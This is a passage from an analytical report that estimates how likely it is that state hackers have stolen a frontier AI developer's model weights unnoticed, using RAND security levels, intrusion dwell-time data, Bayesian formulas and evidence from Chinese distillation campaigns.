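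Less information is available about other developers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies as a group at roughly SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to set security goals for its models, but these goals don't show what level it has reached. No outside review of Google, Meta or xAI seems to be public. None of these ratings covers research ideas, for which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out a separate scale with 44 attack vectors.

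### Plans for SL4 and SL5

According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's safety policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. In 2024 RAND wrote that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. When a model is not in use, SL5 would require its weights to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world.

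*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project to let American laboratories switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A first version of an SL5 standard is meant to keep that option open for 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on slow work, such as buildings and hardware, that companies would have to start now. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes what such a building could look like, though it would have limited connections and fixed software.

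These plans don't affect the imaginary developer's estimate for December 2026, which has to assume a laboratory at about SL3 that faces standard state operations and perhaps an occasional top-priority one.

### From a level to a yearly probability

Let *n* be the number of serious state operations against the developer's weights in a year. Let *q* be the chance that any one of them ends with the state holding a complete copy. (The letter *p* already stands for the prior.) Each operation fails with probability 1 − *q*. If the operations are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one theft in the year is

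1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If attackers mount two operations a year, each with a 15% chance of success, the chance that both fail is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, so the chance of theft that year is 28%. The table gives the results for other values. All of these inputs are illustrative.

| Chance that one operation succeeds (*q*) | One operation a year | Two a year | Five a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 23% |
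| 15% | 15% | 28% | 56% |
| 35% | 35% | 58% | 88% |

With two operations a year, the answer runs from 10% to 58%, and nothing in RAND's definition of SL3 rules out either end.

Here *q* covers the whole operation, from the first break-in to the last file, so it replaces both the break-in rate and the invented one-in-two chance that an intruder then steals the weights. For a model that has existed for one year, the yearly chance of theft is also the prior. The worked example's 20% prior corresponds to two operations a year with a success chance of about 11% each.

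The proposition also requires the copy to be usable, but this should lower *q* only slightly when the thief is a state. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) to run them, and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

### How many serious operations

An operation here means a whole campaign, like RAND's 100 people working for a year. Counting each booby-trapped email separately would make *n* much larger, and *q* would have to be much smaller to compensate.

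*Securing AI Model Weights* estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. It cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which suggests the order of magnitude is right. Each state has to divide its operations among all the foreign ministries, armies, phone companies and arms manufacturers it wants to spy on. If China and Russia each run 100 and aim one in a hundred at the imaginary developer, *n* is two. The one in a hundred is a guess, and getting a real figure would require seeing the states' target lists.

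The chance of theft could be higher because stealing a leading model may cost a state far less than developing one. An OC4 operation costs up to $10 million, so at a 15% success rate, a state would spend up to about $67 million per successful theft. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions. RAND adds that states reuse their tools and access, so each additional operation costs them much less than the full price. A billion-dollar OC5 operation is harder to justify on cost alone, so a state would need to want something from the stolen model that it couldn't get by building its own.

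Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence on state-backed threats, says big technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries. Strider profits when companies believe this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also predicts more attempts, because stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison when a developer makes distillation harder and checks its customers more carefully.

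However, a state that wants a frontier model can target whichever leading laboratory looks easiest to steal from, so a developer with better security than its competitors may face fewer attempts as well as a lower *q*.

### How likely each one is to succeed

A standard state operation can have ten times the people and money of the operations that SL3 should stop. That suggests *q* is well above zero, but it doesn't give a number.

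One way to estimate *q* is from the number of independent security layers at each RAND level. Suppose that a standard state operation gets through each layer 60% of the time. It would then get through SL3's two layers 36% of the time, SL4's four layers 13% of the time and SL5's eight layers less than 2% of the time. On these assumptions, *q* is about 35% at SL3 and doesn't fall to around 15% until SL4. The 60% is invented, and real layers are never fully independent. For example, a senior employee with a good reason to be near the weights may already be past several of them.

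The record of known intrusions gives a lower estimate. If the chance of a break-in is 15% to 40% a year and half of intruders reach the weights, the yearly chance of theft is 7.5% to 20%. With two operations a year, that requires a *q* of 4% to 11%. Part of the difference comes from break-ins that nobody discovered or reported, which the historical rates leave out. The rest could be because states rarely put a full OC4 effort into one company, in which case *n* is too high and *q* may be fine.

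RAND's scores date from 2024, and RAND expected some to go out of date. It marked seven of the 38 attacks, including the manipulation of employees, as attacks whose nature could change very rapidly. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI helps hackers mainly by letting them work faster and against more targets with fewer people at every stage, rather than just by finding new flaws. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) lists some of the cases, including a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced hacking tools.

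If that's right, RAND's classes no longer match their budgets. A ten-person team with $1 million might now manage what took 100 people and $10 million in 2024, which would raise *n*. A real OC4 operation would be stronger too, which would raise *q*. But Anthropic's cases show attackers using AI, and none of those Otto describes is a theft of weights from a frontier laboratory. The cases are a reason to consider higher values of *n* and *q* more likely, but they don't support any particular number.

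### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that the operations are independent, which can't be quite right because they face the same defences, staff and suppliers. Good defences will probably stop both of any two operations, and both may succeed if there is a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server.

With two operations, the independence assumption has a limited effect on the estimate. At a *q* of 15%, the yearly chance of theft ranges from 15%, if the operations always succeed or fail together, to 30%, if they never both succeed. The formula's 28% is near the top of that range, so if the operations aren't independent, the estimate is much more likely to be too high than too low.

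Averaging estimates of *q*, the chance that one operation succeeds, before applying the formula can greatly overstate the yearly chance of theft when there are several operations. For example, if RAND's optimistic and pessimistic experts are equally likely to be right, *q* has an even chance of being 5% or 65%. Putting the average, 35%, into the formula gives a 58% chance of theft for two operations and 99% for ten. The correct method is to calculate the yearly chance separately for 5% and 65% and then average the results, which gives 49% for two operations and 70% for ten. The 99% is too high because, if the optimists are right, all ten operations would still fail about 60% of the time.

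One operation can also change the next one's chance of success. Attackers can learn the network's layout from a failed attempt. If that raised the second operation's chance from 15% to 25%, the yearly figure would rise from 28% to 36%. If the developer instead noticed the failed attempt and made repairs that cut the second chance to 5%, the yearly figure would fall to 19%. So a developer that has caught and studied an intruder might reasonably lower its estimate for the following months, provided it found everything the intruder left behind.

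The operations don't have to be equally strong either. Suppose that on top of the two standard operations there is a 10% chance of a top-priority one, which would succeed 70% of the time. The chance of theft by a top-priority operation is then 7%, which raises the yearly chance of theft from 28% to 33%. If the developer thought a top-priority operation was certain to happen, the yearly chance would be 78%, and the standard operations would account for only 8 points of it.

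### A numerical reading of SL5

A commenter on an AI safety forum interprets SL5 as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority effort to steal the weights fails over two years. That leaves a 10–20% chance of theft over two years, or roughly 5–11% a year. This is one person's interpretation, and RAND's phrase "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" would also fit a much higher chance of theft.

Still, it is a useful comparison for the lowest value of *q*. Two standard operations a year, with a 5% chance each, give a 19% chance of theft over two years. A developer that chose 5% would therefore be assuming that an SL3 laboratory resists standard state operations about as well as an SL5 laboratory, on the commenter's reading, resists the most determined ones. This is possible, because the standard operations have a tenth of the people and a hundredth of the money. But the SL5 laboratory's defences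 are designed for the attackers in this comparison, while the SL3 laboratory's are one level below those designed for standard state operations. For a developer at SL3, 5% is therefore optimistic, and the 11% behind the worked example's prior is also optimistic, though less so.

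## How long intruders go unnoticed

The worked example has so far used an invented 75% for the undetected share *s*, the share of thefts that the victim would still not know about today. Estimates of *s* usually start from dwell time, the time from an intruder's first access to detection. If somebody breaks in on 1 March and the company notices on 15 March, the dwell time is 14 days.

The most widely quoted figure for how long intruders go unnoticed is 14 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives this as the median for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median was 11 days in 2024 and, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), 146 days in 2015.

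Part of that long fall comes from ransomware rather than from catching spies sooner. Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and demand money, so they have to announce themselves. In 44% of the ransomware cases from 2025, the victim first learned of the break-in from the attackers. Google Cloud (2024) lists ransomware among the causes of shorter dwell times.

Spies, who have no reason to reveal themselves, went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers who get themselves hired by foreign companies. The longest times come from intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a back door that suspected Chinese hackers install on network equipment. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) puts the mean for these intrusions at 393 days, which *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) rounds to nearly 400. The 14 and 122 days are medians, and a few very long intrusions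 can pull a mean well above the median.

The BRICKSTORM hackers are a worrying comparison for an AI developer. They broke into technology companies, among others, and in several cases used valid credentials to log in to internal code-hosting systems and download whole repositories. They hid on equipment that security teams often leave off their inventories and that can't run the monitoring software used on laptops and servers.

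Victims found 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders alerted them to 34%, and the attackers announced the remaining 14%. Excluding those the attackers announced, victims found about 60% and outsiders 40%. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm and nine when the victim did, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

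### When the logs run out

Companies keep logs of who signed in, from where, and how much data moved. Logs take up storage, so many companies delete them after 90 days.

Suppose an intruder got in on 1 January 2025, copied the weights ten days later, and stayed for the BRICKSTORM average of 393 days. The company finds the intruder on 29 January 2026, but its logs only go back to the end of October 2025. The first ten months are missing, so investigators can't see from the logs how the intruder got in or whether it took anything during that time.

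Yoder and colleagues found in many of their cases that the intruders had been inside for longer than the logs went back, and that the traces of the first entry were gone. A dwell time of 393 days is unusually long, but the median for espionage is 122 days, so more than half of known espionage intrusions outlast a 90-day log.

Missing logs also make dwell times less reliable. Investigators who can't find the first entry have to date it from the oldest surviving trace, and the real entry may be earlier. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) analysed 2,123 breach reports from 2012 to 2020, about 11% of which had no known breach date.

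Keeping logs longer helps only if the intruder doesn't delete or alter them. Mandiant describes attackers who wipe system logs and falsify the dates on files they have changed. It recommends sending logs immediately to a central store that an intruder on the original machine can't reach.

### The intrusions missing from the figures

The main flaw in all of these figures is that they include only intrusions that somebody found.

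The reported median time to discovery can be too low because it leaves out intrusions that nobody finds. If victims discover five of nine break-ins, after 5, 10, 30, 100 and 200 days, and never discover the other four, a consultant who sees only those five will report a median of 30 days. Ranking all nine by length puts the four undiscovered ones last, so the true median is 200 days, almost seven times the reported one. If the victims had missed one more, the median would have no finite value.

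The bias comes mainly from intrusions that are never discovered. Mandiant groups its cases by the year it investigated them, so a break-in from 2023 that was discovered in 2025 counts at its full length. If the number of break-ins is steady from year to year, late discoveries from earlier years offset this year's break-ins that are still undiscovered. If the number is growing, the late discoveries don't quite offset the undiscovered break-ins, and the reported median is too short.

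Mandiant also sees only some of the victims, and what it finds depends on what people know to look for. It released a tool for finding BRICKSTORM, and it knows of several customers who discovered the back door by scanning their old backups. The 122-day median leaves out intrusions by spy groups whose tools nobody has identified yet.

### Months or years?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* states that most advanced persistent threats, such as state hackers, "persist for years before discovery". If this is right, Mandiant's estimate of 122 days is far too short.

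But the source that RAND cites for it, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), measures how long zero-day flaws stay secret, not how long intruders go unnoticed. It covers more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after a researcher first found them. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

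Long-lived flaws make it easier for states to break in, but they don't show how long states stay. A hacker could use a flaw that has been secret for seven years and get caught the same afternoon, or get in through a flaw that the software's maker fixes the next day and then stay for years with a stolen password. This citation therefore doesn't support RAND's claim, though RAND may still be right, since its experts know about operations that the public doesn't.

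A better study of dwell times would need to account for intrusions that are still undiscovered, as Ablon and Bogart did for exploits. More than half of the exploits in their data were still unknown to the public, and they used statistical techniques that count the lifetime of such an exploit as "at least this long" instead of dropping it. They could do this because the people who supplied the data had a list of the exploits they were keeping secret. Only attackers have a comparable list of undiscovered intrusions.

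Many of RAND's national security experts also said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. As with the NSA targets Ladish cites, some of the victims may have found the intruder and kept quiet, so this is only weak evidence about how many intrusions victims fail to detect.

### Finding the intruder and finding out what left

Dwell time ends when somebody finds the intruder. To know about a theft, the developer must then learn that data left the network, and then identify it. Each step can take weeks, and a victim may fail at any of them. Fireworks AI announced that models were affected a month after finding its intruder, and after nine months Microsoft still didn't know whether the group with its signing key had taken other keys.

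The BRICKSTORM hackers made each of these steps harder. In at least two cases they copied entire virtual servers, including ones that held passwords. They kept the copies switched off, so the security software on them never ran. They deleted the copies soon afterwards, in one logged case less than half an hour after making the copy. In several cases the hackers had already removed the back door, and investigators found it only in backup images. Without those backups, the victims might never have learned of the break-in.

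Mandiant warns that companies without firm evidence may have to assume that everything was taken and tell customers so. An AI developer in this position knows that someone broke in, but not whether they stole the weights. If the intruder did steal them and the proof is gone, the theft could stay undetected permanently.

Finding the intruder also doesn't bring the weights back. Google Cloud reports that Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients to test their defenses, take five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives. A real intruder who worked that fast and was found on day 14 would have had the data for at least a week. Weights take longer to copy than a password database, especially if the developer limits how fast data can leave, so the developer has some chance of stopping the transfer partway.

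Once a thief has copied the weights, they can delete their tools and leave, which avoids most of the risk of being caught later. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how intruders communicate with the machines they have taken over, explains that defenders can catch a break-in as it happens only if their tools work at that moment. If the intruder stays, a single mistake can expose them at any later time, and the defender's tools may improve in the meantime. After a thief leaves, the defender can find only old traces, many of which are lost when the logs are deleted.

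A state that steals a model has a reason to stay in the developer's network, because the developer will train a better model next year. But staying risks exposing the first theft. Dwell times from long espionage campaigns may therefore reflect the thieves who are easiest to find, and a state that wanted only one particular model could be much harder to detect.

### Calculating the undetected share

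To turn a dwell time into *s*, we need to know when thefts happen and how the chance of discovery changes afterwards. The simplest assumption is that thefts are spread evenly over the past year and that each one has the same chance of discovery every day. The share still secret then follows an exponential curve, like the decay of a radioactive material. If the median is *m* days, half the thefts are still secret after *m* days, a quarter after 2*m*, and so on. After *t* days the share is

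2^(−*t*/*m*)

With a median of 122 days, 84% of month-old thefts would still be unknown, compared with 13% of year-old ones. Averaging over every age from zero to 365 days gives the share of the whole year's thefts that are still unknown. Call it *f*:

*f* = *m* / (365 × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−365/*m*))

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. For a median of 122 days, the first factor is 0.482 and the second is 0.874, so *f*, their product, is about 42%. With a median of 14 days, *f* is about 6%, and with a median of 400 days it is about 74%.

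The "nearly 400 days" figure for BRICKSTORM is a mean, so treating it as a median overstates *f*. On an exponential curve, the median is 69% of the mean, so a mean of 393 days corresponds to a median of about 272 days. Using that median lowers *f* from 74% to 65%.

The formula so far assumes that every theft comes to light eventually. Let *u* be the share that never does, either because nobody finds the intruder or because nobody can establish what the intruder took. All of those are unknown today, along with a fraction *f* of the rest:

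*s* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

If a quarter of thefts stay secret for good and the rest follow the 122-day curve, *s* is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.42, or about 57%. The table gives other combinations. The values of *u* are illustrative.

| Median time to discovery | *s* if every theft comes to light eventually | *s* if 25% never do | *s* if 50% never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions) | 6% | 29% | 53% |
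| 122 days (espionage) | 42% | 57% | 71% |
| 272 days (BRICKSTORM, from its mean) | 65% | 74% | 83% |
| 400 days | 74% | 81% | 87% |

The worked example's 75% is therefore close to what we'd get if the thief were as hard to find as the BRICKSTORM hackers and a quarter of thefts were never discovered. With the espionage median, *u* would have to be about 57% to reach 75%.

These results are for a model that has existed for one year. The developer of a newer model has had less time to discover a theft. With the espionage median and no thefts that stay secret forever, the developer would be unaware of 62% of thefts of a six-month-old model and 24% of thefts of a two-year-old model. The share also rises if thefts cluster towards the end of the period, as they would if attackers became more interested in the model over time.

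The table also measures time from the break-in until somebody finds the intruder. If the developer then needs another 30 days to work out that the weights were stolen, the 42% rises to 49%. The intruder takes a few days after getting in to finish copying the weights, which lowers the figure slightly because the theft happens only once the copy is finished.

### Choosing *u*

We can't measure *u* from any dataset, because *u* describes cases that nobody has found. We can only look for values that fit other evidence.

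RAND's claim about years implies a value for *u*, the share of state intrusions that are never detected. Suppose "most" means just over half and "years" means at least two. On the 122-day curve, only about 2% of intrusions last that long. For RAND and Mandiant both to be right, roughly half of all state intrusions would have to go undetected forever or for many years. Ladish argues that victims never detect most state attacks, which would put *u* above 50%.

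The role of outsiders in discovery also suggests a fairly high value. They made about 40% of the discoveries that didn't come from the attackers themselves. Some outsiders notice stolen data or passwords in use, but a state that runs stolen weights on its own machines gives them nothing like that to notice. Outsiders also find intrusions in other ways, though, such as by tracking the servers that hackers use, and this would work for a theft of weights too. So 40% is probably too high an estimate of the share of discoveries a developer would lose, especially since the developer might eventually make some of them itself.

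An AI developer may notice intruders sooner than Mandiant's typical client does. RAND's SL3 measures include automatic checks for unusual activity around the weights, frequent searches for signs of a break-in, and decoys that only an intruder would touch. Few of Mandiant's clients are likely to watch one set of files that closely. The weights are also enormous, which makes copying them out easier to notice. But these measures mostly protect the copies the developer knows about, and would do less against someone who found a forgotten copy or had permission to move the files.

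A *u* of 25% to 50% seems reasonable for a state thief, although 10% or 70% wouldn't contradict any of this evidence. That range gives an *s* of 57% to 71% with the espionage median and 74% to 83% with BRICKSTORM's.

### Does discovery follow an exponential curve?

Not exactly. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) offers a test, using 150 breaches with an exact discovery time from VCDB, a public database of security incidents. The times ran from 10 hours to six years, with a mean of 198 days. An exponential curve with that mean makes definite predictions:

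| Discovered within | Exponential curve | Actual breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10% | 23% |
| 60 days | 26% | 33% |
| 198 days | 63% | 72% |

Victims found many more breaches in the first few weeks than the curve predicts. Since the mean is the same, the breaches they missed at first must have gone unnoticed for longer than the curve predicts. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* found the same pattern in its larger sample, where the median time to identify a breach was much shorter than the mean.

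A likely explanation is that the data include both noisy and quiet intruders. Victims catch the noisy ones quickly, so after a month or two most of those left are quiet. The daily chance of discovery therefore falls with time, and it probably falls again when the logs expire. It can also rise suddenly, as it did when Mandiant published instructions for finding BRICKSTORM and companies that had noticed nothing for a year searched for it.

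The exponential curve's misfit has little effect on the estimate of *s*. Joining the points in the VCDB data gives an *f* of about 40%, while the exponential curve with the same mean gives 46%. Raising *u* from 25% to 50% changes *s* by more than twice as much as this difference in *f* does. But criminals were probably behind most of these breaches, so they are only a rough guide to the shape of the curve for spies.

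Companies' delays in reporting breaches provide another comparison. According to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023), 65% of breaches from early 2012 that affected more than 500 Californians were reported within two quarters. For breaches from late 2021, reaching 65% took three quarters. If the delays follow an exponential curve, their medians are about 120 and 180 days. Using the longer median would raise *f* from 42% to about 54%. Reporting comes after discovery, and often after legal review, so these delays better match the time until the public learns of a theft than the time until the developer does.

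The curve fits poorly when the median is 14 days. It predicts that only 0.2% of intrusions last longer than 122 days. But espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, and half of the espionage cases lasted longer than that. If espionage's share of cases is similar to its share of groups, about 8% of all intrusions lasted more than 122 days, roughly 30 times the curve's prediction. The 6% in the table is therefore too low even for an average intruder, and that row is unsuitable for a developer worried about a foreign state.

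The same mixing could affect the espionage figure, because some spies are careless and others are careful. Suppose the careless half have a median of 30 days and the careful half a median of 400. The overall median is then about 86 days. Putting 86 days into the formula gives an *f* of 32%, but calculating *f* for each half separately and averaging gives the correct answer, 43%. Nearly all the thefts still secret after a year would belong to the careful half, and the chance of discovering one of those in the following month is only about 5%.

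## Whether the lack of any sign shows that nothing was taken

A developer that has found no theft should lower its estimate of the chance that one happened. The more likely it was to notice a theft, the more it should lower the estimate.

If nobody took the weights, the developer has certainly found no theft. If somebody did, it has still found nothing with probability *s*, the undetected share. Finding nothing is therefore *s* times as likely after a theft as without one, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of a theft by *s*. Odds compare the chance of a theft with the chance of no theft, so a prior of 30% means odds of 30 to 70. Turning the odds back into a probability gives the formula already used for the imaginary developer:

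posterior = *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

A prior of 30% is close to the 28% that comes from two operations a year with a 15% chance of success each. With that prior and an *s* of 50%, the odds of theft fall from 30:70 to 15:70, which gives a posterior of 15/85, or about 18%.

| Undetected share (*s*) | Prior of 20% | Prior of 30% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
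| 80% | 17% | 26% | 44% |
| 100% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Finding no sign of a theft should lower a developer's estimate only to the extent that it could have detected one. The developer in the bottom row has no way of noticing a theft, so finding nothing should leave its estimate unchanged.

The dwell times of known spies suggested that *s*, the probability that a theft would have gone unnoticed so far, is 57% to 83% for a year-old model. In that range, seeing no sign of theft lowers a 30% prior to between 20% and 26%. For the probability to fall below 1%, the developer would have to be able to detect about 98% of thefts.

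A developer can reduce *s* by searching harder. In the worked example, the prior is 20%, *s* is 75% and the posterior is 16%. If the developer hires investigators whose methods would uncover 40% of the thefts that are still hidden, and they find nothing, *s* falls to 45% and the posterior to 10%. If their methods would uncover only 5% of hidden thefts, the posterior falls only to 15%. The investigators would report "no evidence of theft" in both cases, so anyone relying on such a report needs to ask how likely they were to find a theft if there had been one. Repeating the same search of the same logs adds little, because it will mostly miss whatever the first search missed.

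### "If somebody had stolen it, we would know"

The argument that the lack of any sign means nothing was taken has four premises: copying terabytes would raise an alarm, a thief would use the model visibly, intelligence agencies would learn of the theft, and they would tell the developer.

Stealing a model would plausibly set off an alarm because the files are so large. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that large, fast transfers are easier to detect and respond to. There is also rarely a good reason to send a complete set of weights to an unfamiliar destination.

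However, developers regularly copy their own weights to new servers, to backups and to the cloud companies that run the model for customers, so an alarm has to pick out one unauthorised copy among many authorised ones. It may not go off if the thief is an employee with permission to move the files, and an alarm on the developer's network can't detect a copy taken from a supplier. Research on detecting weights that leave through a model's own output covers only one route of theft. The premise is reasonable for copies that the developer knows about and watches closely, but much weaker for the rest.

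One reason to expect visible signs of a theft is that a stolen model is worth little until somebody runs it. A government might give the model to its own companies, whose products would suddenly improve. Wider use would also mean that more people could reveal the theft.

A state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it to itself. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a thief such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access, because it lacks the chips to match the original developer's prices. Selling access would also let the developer examine the model and recognise it, and could badly damage the thief's diplomatic relations. Banerjee sees more value in private uses. The thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons work, or steal an unreleased model and use it to speed up its own AI research. The source is a short blog post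 rather than a study of what thieves do, but the incentives it describes are convincing, since a spy service can use a stolen model for spying without showing it to anyone.

Intelligence agencies can watch the thief as well as the victim, so they might learn of a theft that left no trace at the developer. Running a frontier model for many users takes a data centre, engineers and a budget, and anyone who works on the project could become a source. American agencies knew about nearly all the intrusions that the Senate counted at Transportation Command's contractors, but the Senate could count only intrusions that somebody had found.

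The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI offers some evidence of how much the agencies know about Chinese AI companies. It lists the versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from which some of the companies copied answers, but American developers' own records could have supplied most of that. It is harder to learn from those records whether the Chinese government knew about the copying, and the agencies said only that it "likely" did, nearly two years after the campaigns began. The agencies may know more than they published, but the advisory is weak evidence that they would quickly learn of a theft known to one small unit of a foreign intelligence service.

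If an agency did learn of a theft, it would have a strong reason to warn the developer, which could then fix the vulnerability before its next model. The US government also says it wants to share more information. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* describes a White House plan to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation.

Warnings about distillation are easier to share, though, because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. A warning about stolen weights might reveal that the agency has a source inside the thief's government, and the developer's response could expose that source. Offices also fail to pass warnings on to each other, and Transportation Command never learned of most of the intrusions at the contractors. And an agency might tell only one or two employees with security clearances, who couldn't tell the colleagues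 writing the company's safety plan.

### Putting the premises together

The argument doesn't need every premise to hold. An alarm would be enough by itself, and so would visible use. Intelligence helps only if an agency both learns of the theft and tells the developer. Let *a* be the chance that an alarm reveals the theft, *b* the chance that visible use does, *c* the chance that an agency learns of it and *d* the chance that the agency then passes the news on. If these are independent, the share of thefts that stay hidden is

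*s* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *cd*)

To take invented numbers, a theft might have a 30% chance of setting off an alarm, a 10% chance of leading to visible use of the model, and a 40% chance of being discovered by an agency, which would then have a 50% chance of disclosing it. The probability that a theft leaves no sign, *s*, is then 0.7 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), or about 50%. With that value, seeing no sign lowers a 30% prior probability of theft to 18%.

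Somebody more confident might put all four premises at 70%. None of them is then very reliable, but *s* is only about 5%, and the probability of theft falls from 30% to 2%. The best argument for treating the lack of any sign as evidence that nothing was taken is that several mediocre chances of discovery can add up to a very good one.

The weak point is the assumption that the four premises are independent. A thief skilled enough to avoid the alarm will probably also keep the model on a closed network and restrict it to a small team. Suppose a quarter of thefts are by thieves so careful that none of the four premises holds, and the confident figures apply to the rest. Then *s* is 28% instead of 5%, and the posterior is 11% instead of 2%. Making the alarm better at catching careless thieves would hardly change these results.

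### Possible signs of a theft

The more likely a sign is after a theft than without one, the more it raises the probability of theft. If it is four times as likely, seeing it quadruples the odds. The absence of the sign is strong evidence against a theft only if a theft would usually have produced it.

Forensic investigators look for traces of an intruder, such as hacking tools, odd log-ins and records of large transfers. These can settle whether a model was stolen, because they may show which files left and when. Finding nothing is much less informative if the logs from the relevant months are gone. Searches for known hacking tools are also getting less reliable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian spies whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's tools, then rebuilt any that were detected. Public reporting links the group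 to Midnight Blizzard, which broke into Microsoft's email in 2023. Against such a group, investigators would do better to look for behaviour that is harder to change, such as an account reading files it has never needed before.

If a decoy file made to look like the weights has been opened, and the developer has ruled out its own backup and scanning software, an intruder or a dishonest employee is by far the most likely explanation. An untouched decoy is weak evidence that nothing was taken, because a dishonest employee who knows where the real weights are will ignore it, and it can't reveal a theft that happened before the developer put it there.

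Hidden markers could identify a model after it has been stolen. Banerjee suggests training the model to give a particular response to a secret phrase. If a suspicious model appears in public, the developer can enter the phrase and check for that response. The test could distinguish theft from distillation, because a rival that trained only on the model's ordinary answers would probably never have seen the secret response.

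The test can still give a false alarm if a service secretly forwards requests to the original model. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, according to Anthropic. If the secret phrase were forwarded this way, the original model would give the right response from the developer's own servers, even if nobody had stolen it. To rule this out, the developer would need to check whether the phrase had just arrived in its own traffic. A marker also can't reveal a theft if the thief never lets an outsider use the model.

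Only intelligence from inside the rival state could reveal a copy used entirely in secret. A document or recording showing the developer's files on a foreign government's machines would be close to proof. An informant's claim that "we have the American model" would be weaker evidence, since the informant might mean a collection of copied answers or access through fake accounts. The developer can't gather this kind of evidence itself, and it can learn little from the absence of a warning unless it has reason to think that an agency is looking and would warn it.

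Sudden gains by rival models are the easiest sign of theft to see, but also the hardest to interpret. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, compares the best Chinese and American models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The Chinese model was roughly 26 points behind in September 2023 and only about three behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown back to about nine. A single theft could produce this pattern if the thief caught up suddenly and then slowly fell behind as the victim improved its own models. Distillation or good engineering by DeepSeek could also produce it. SCSP credits Chinese companies with real engineering gains and warns that test scores alone can't distinguish these from the effects of distillation.

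Suppose analysts would see a jump like this 50% of the time if a state had the weights and 40% of the time if it didn't. Seeing one would raise the worked example's estimate from 16% to only 19%. The absence of a jump is also only weak evidence against theft, because a spy service that keeps a stolen model to itself won't improve any company's test scores.

### How distillation confuses the evidence

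Widespread distillation makes it hard to tell whether a rival's gains come from a stolen model. According to the September advisory, distillation made model development significantly faster and cheaper for the six Chinese companies that the agencies accused. The agencies also linked particular products to their sources, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 to data from Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic has published its own counts for two periods, the first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and the second in its September report. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

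| Company | Disclosure | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

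The September report attributes new campaigns since February to seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. In June, Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so this figure can't be added to the table's.

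Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in publicising the campaigns. But it describes specific evidence. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and details of the requests from Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff. The agencies were less careful with dates. Their advisory says DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This makes the advisory a poor guide to which answers went into which Chinese model, though it doesn't undermine the main accusation.

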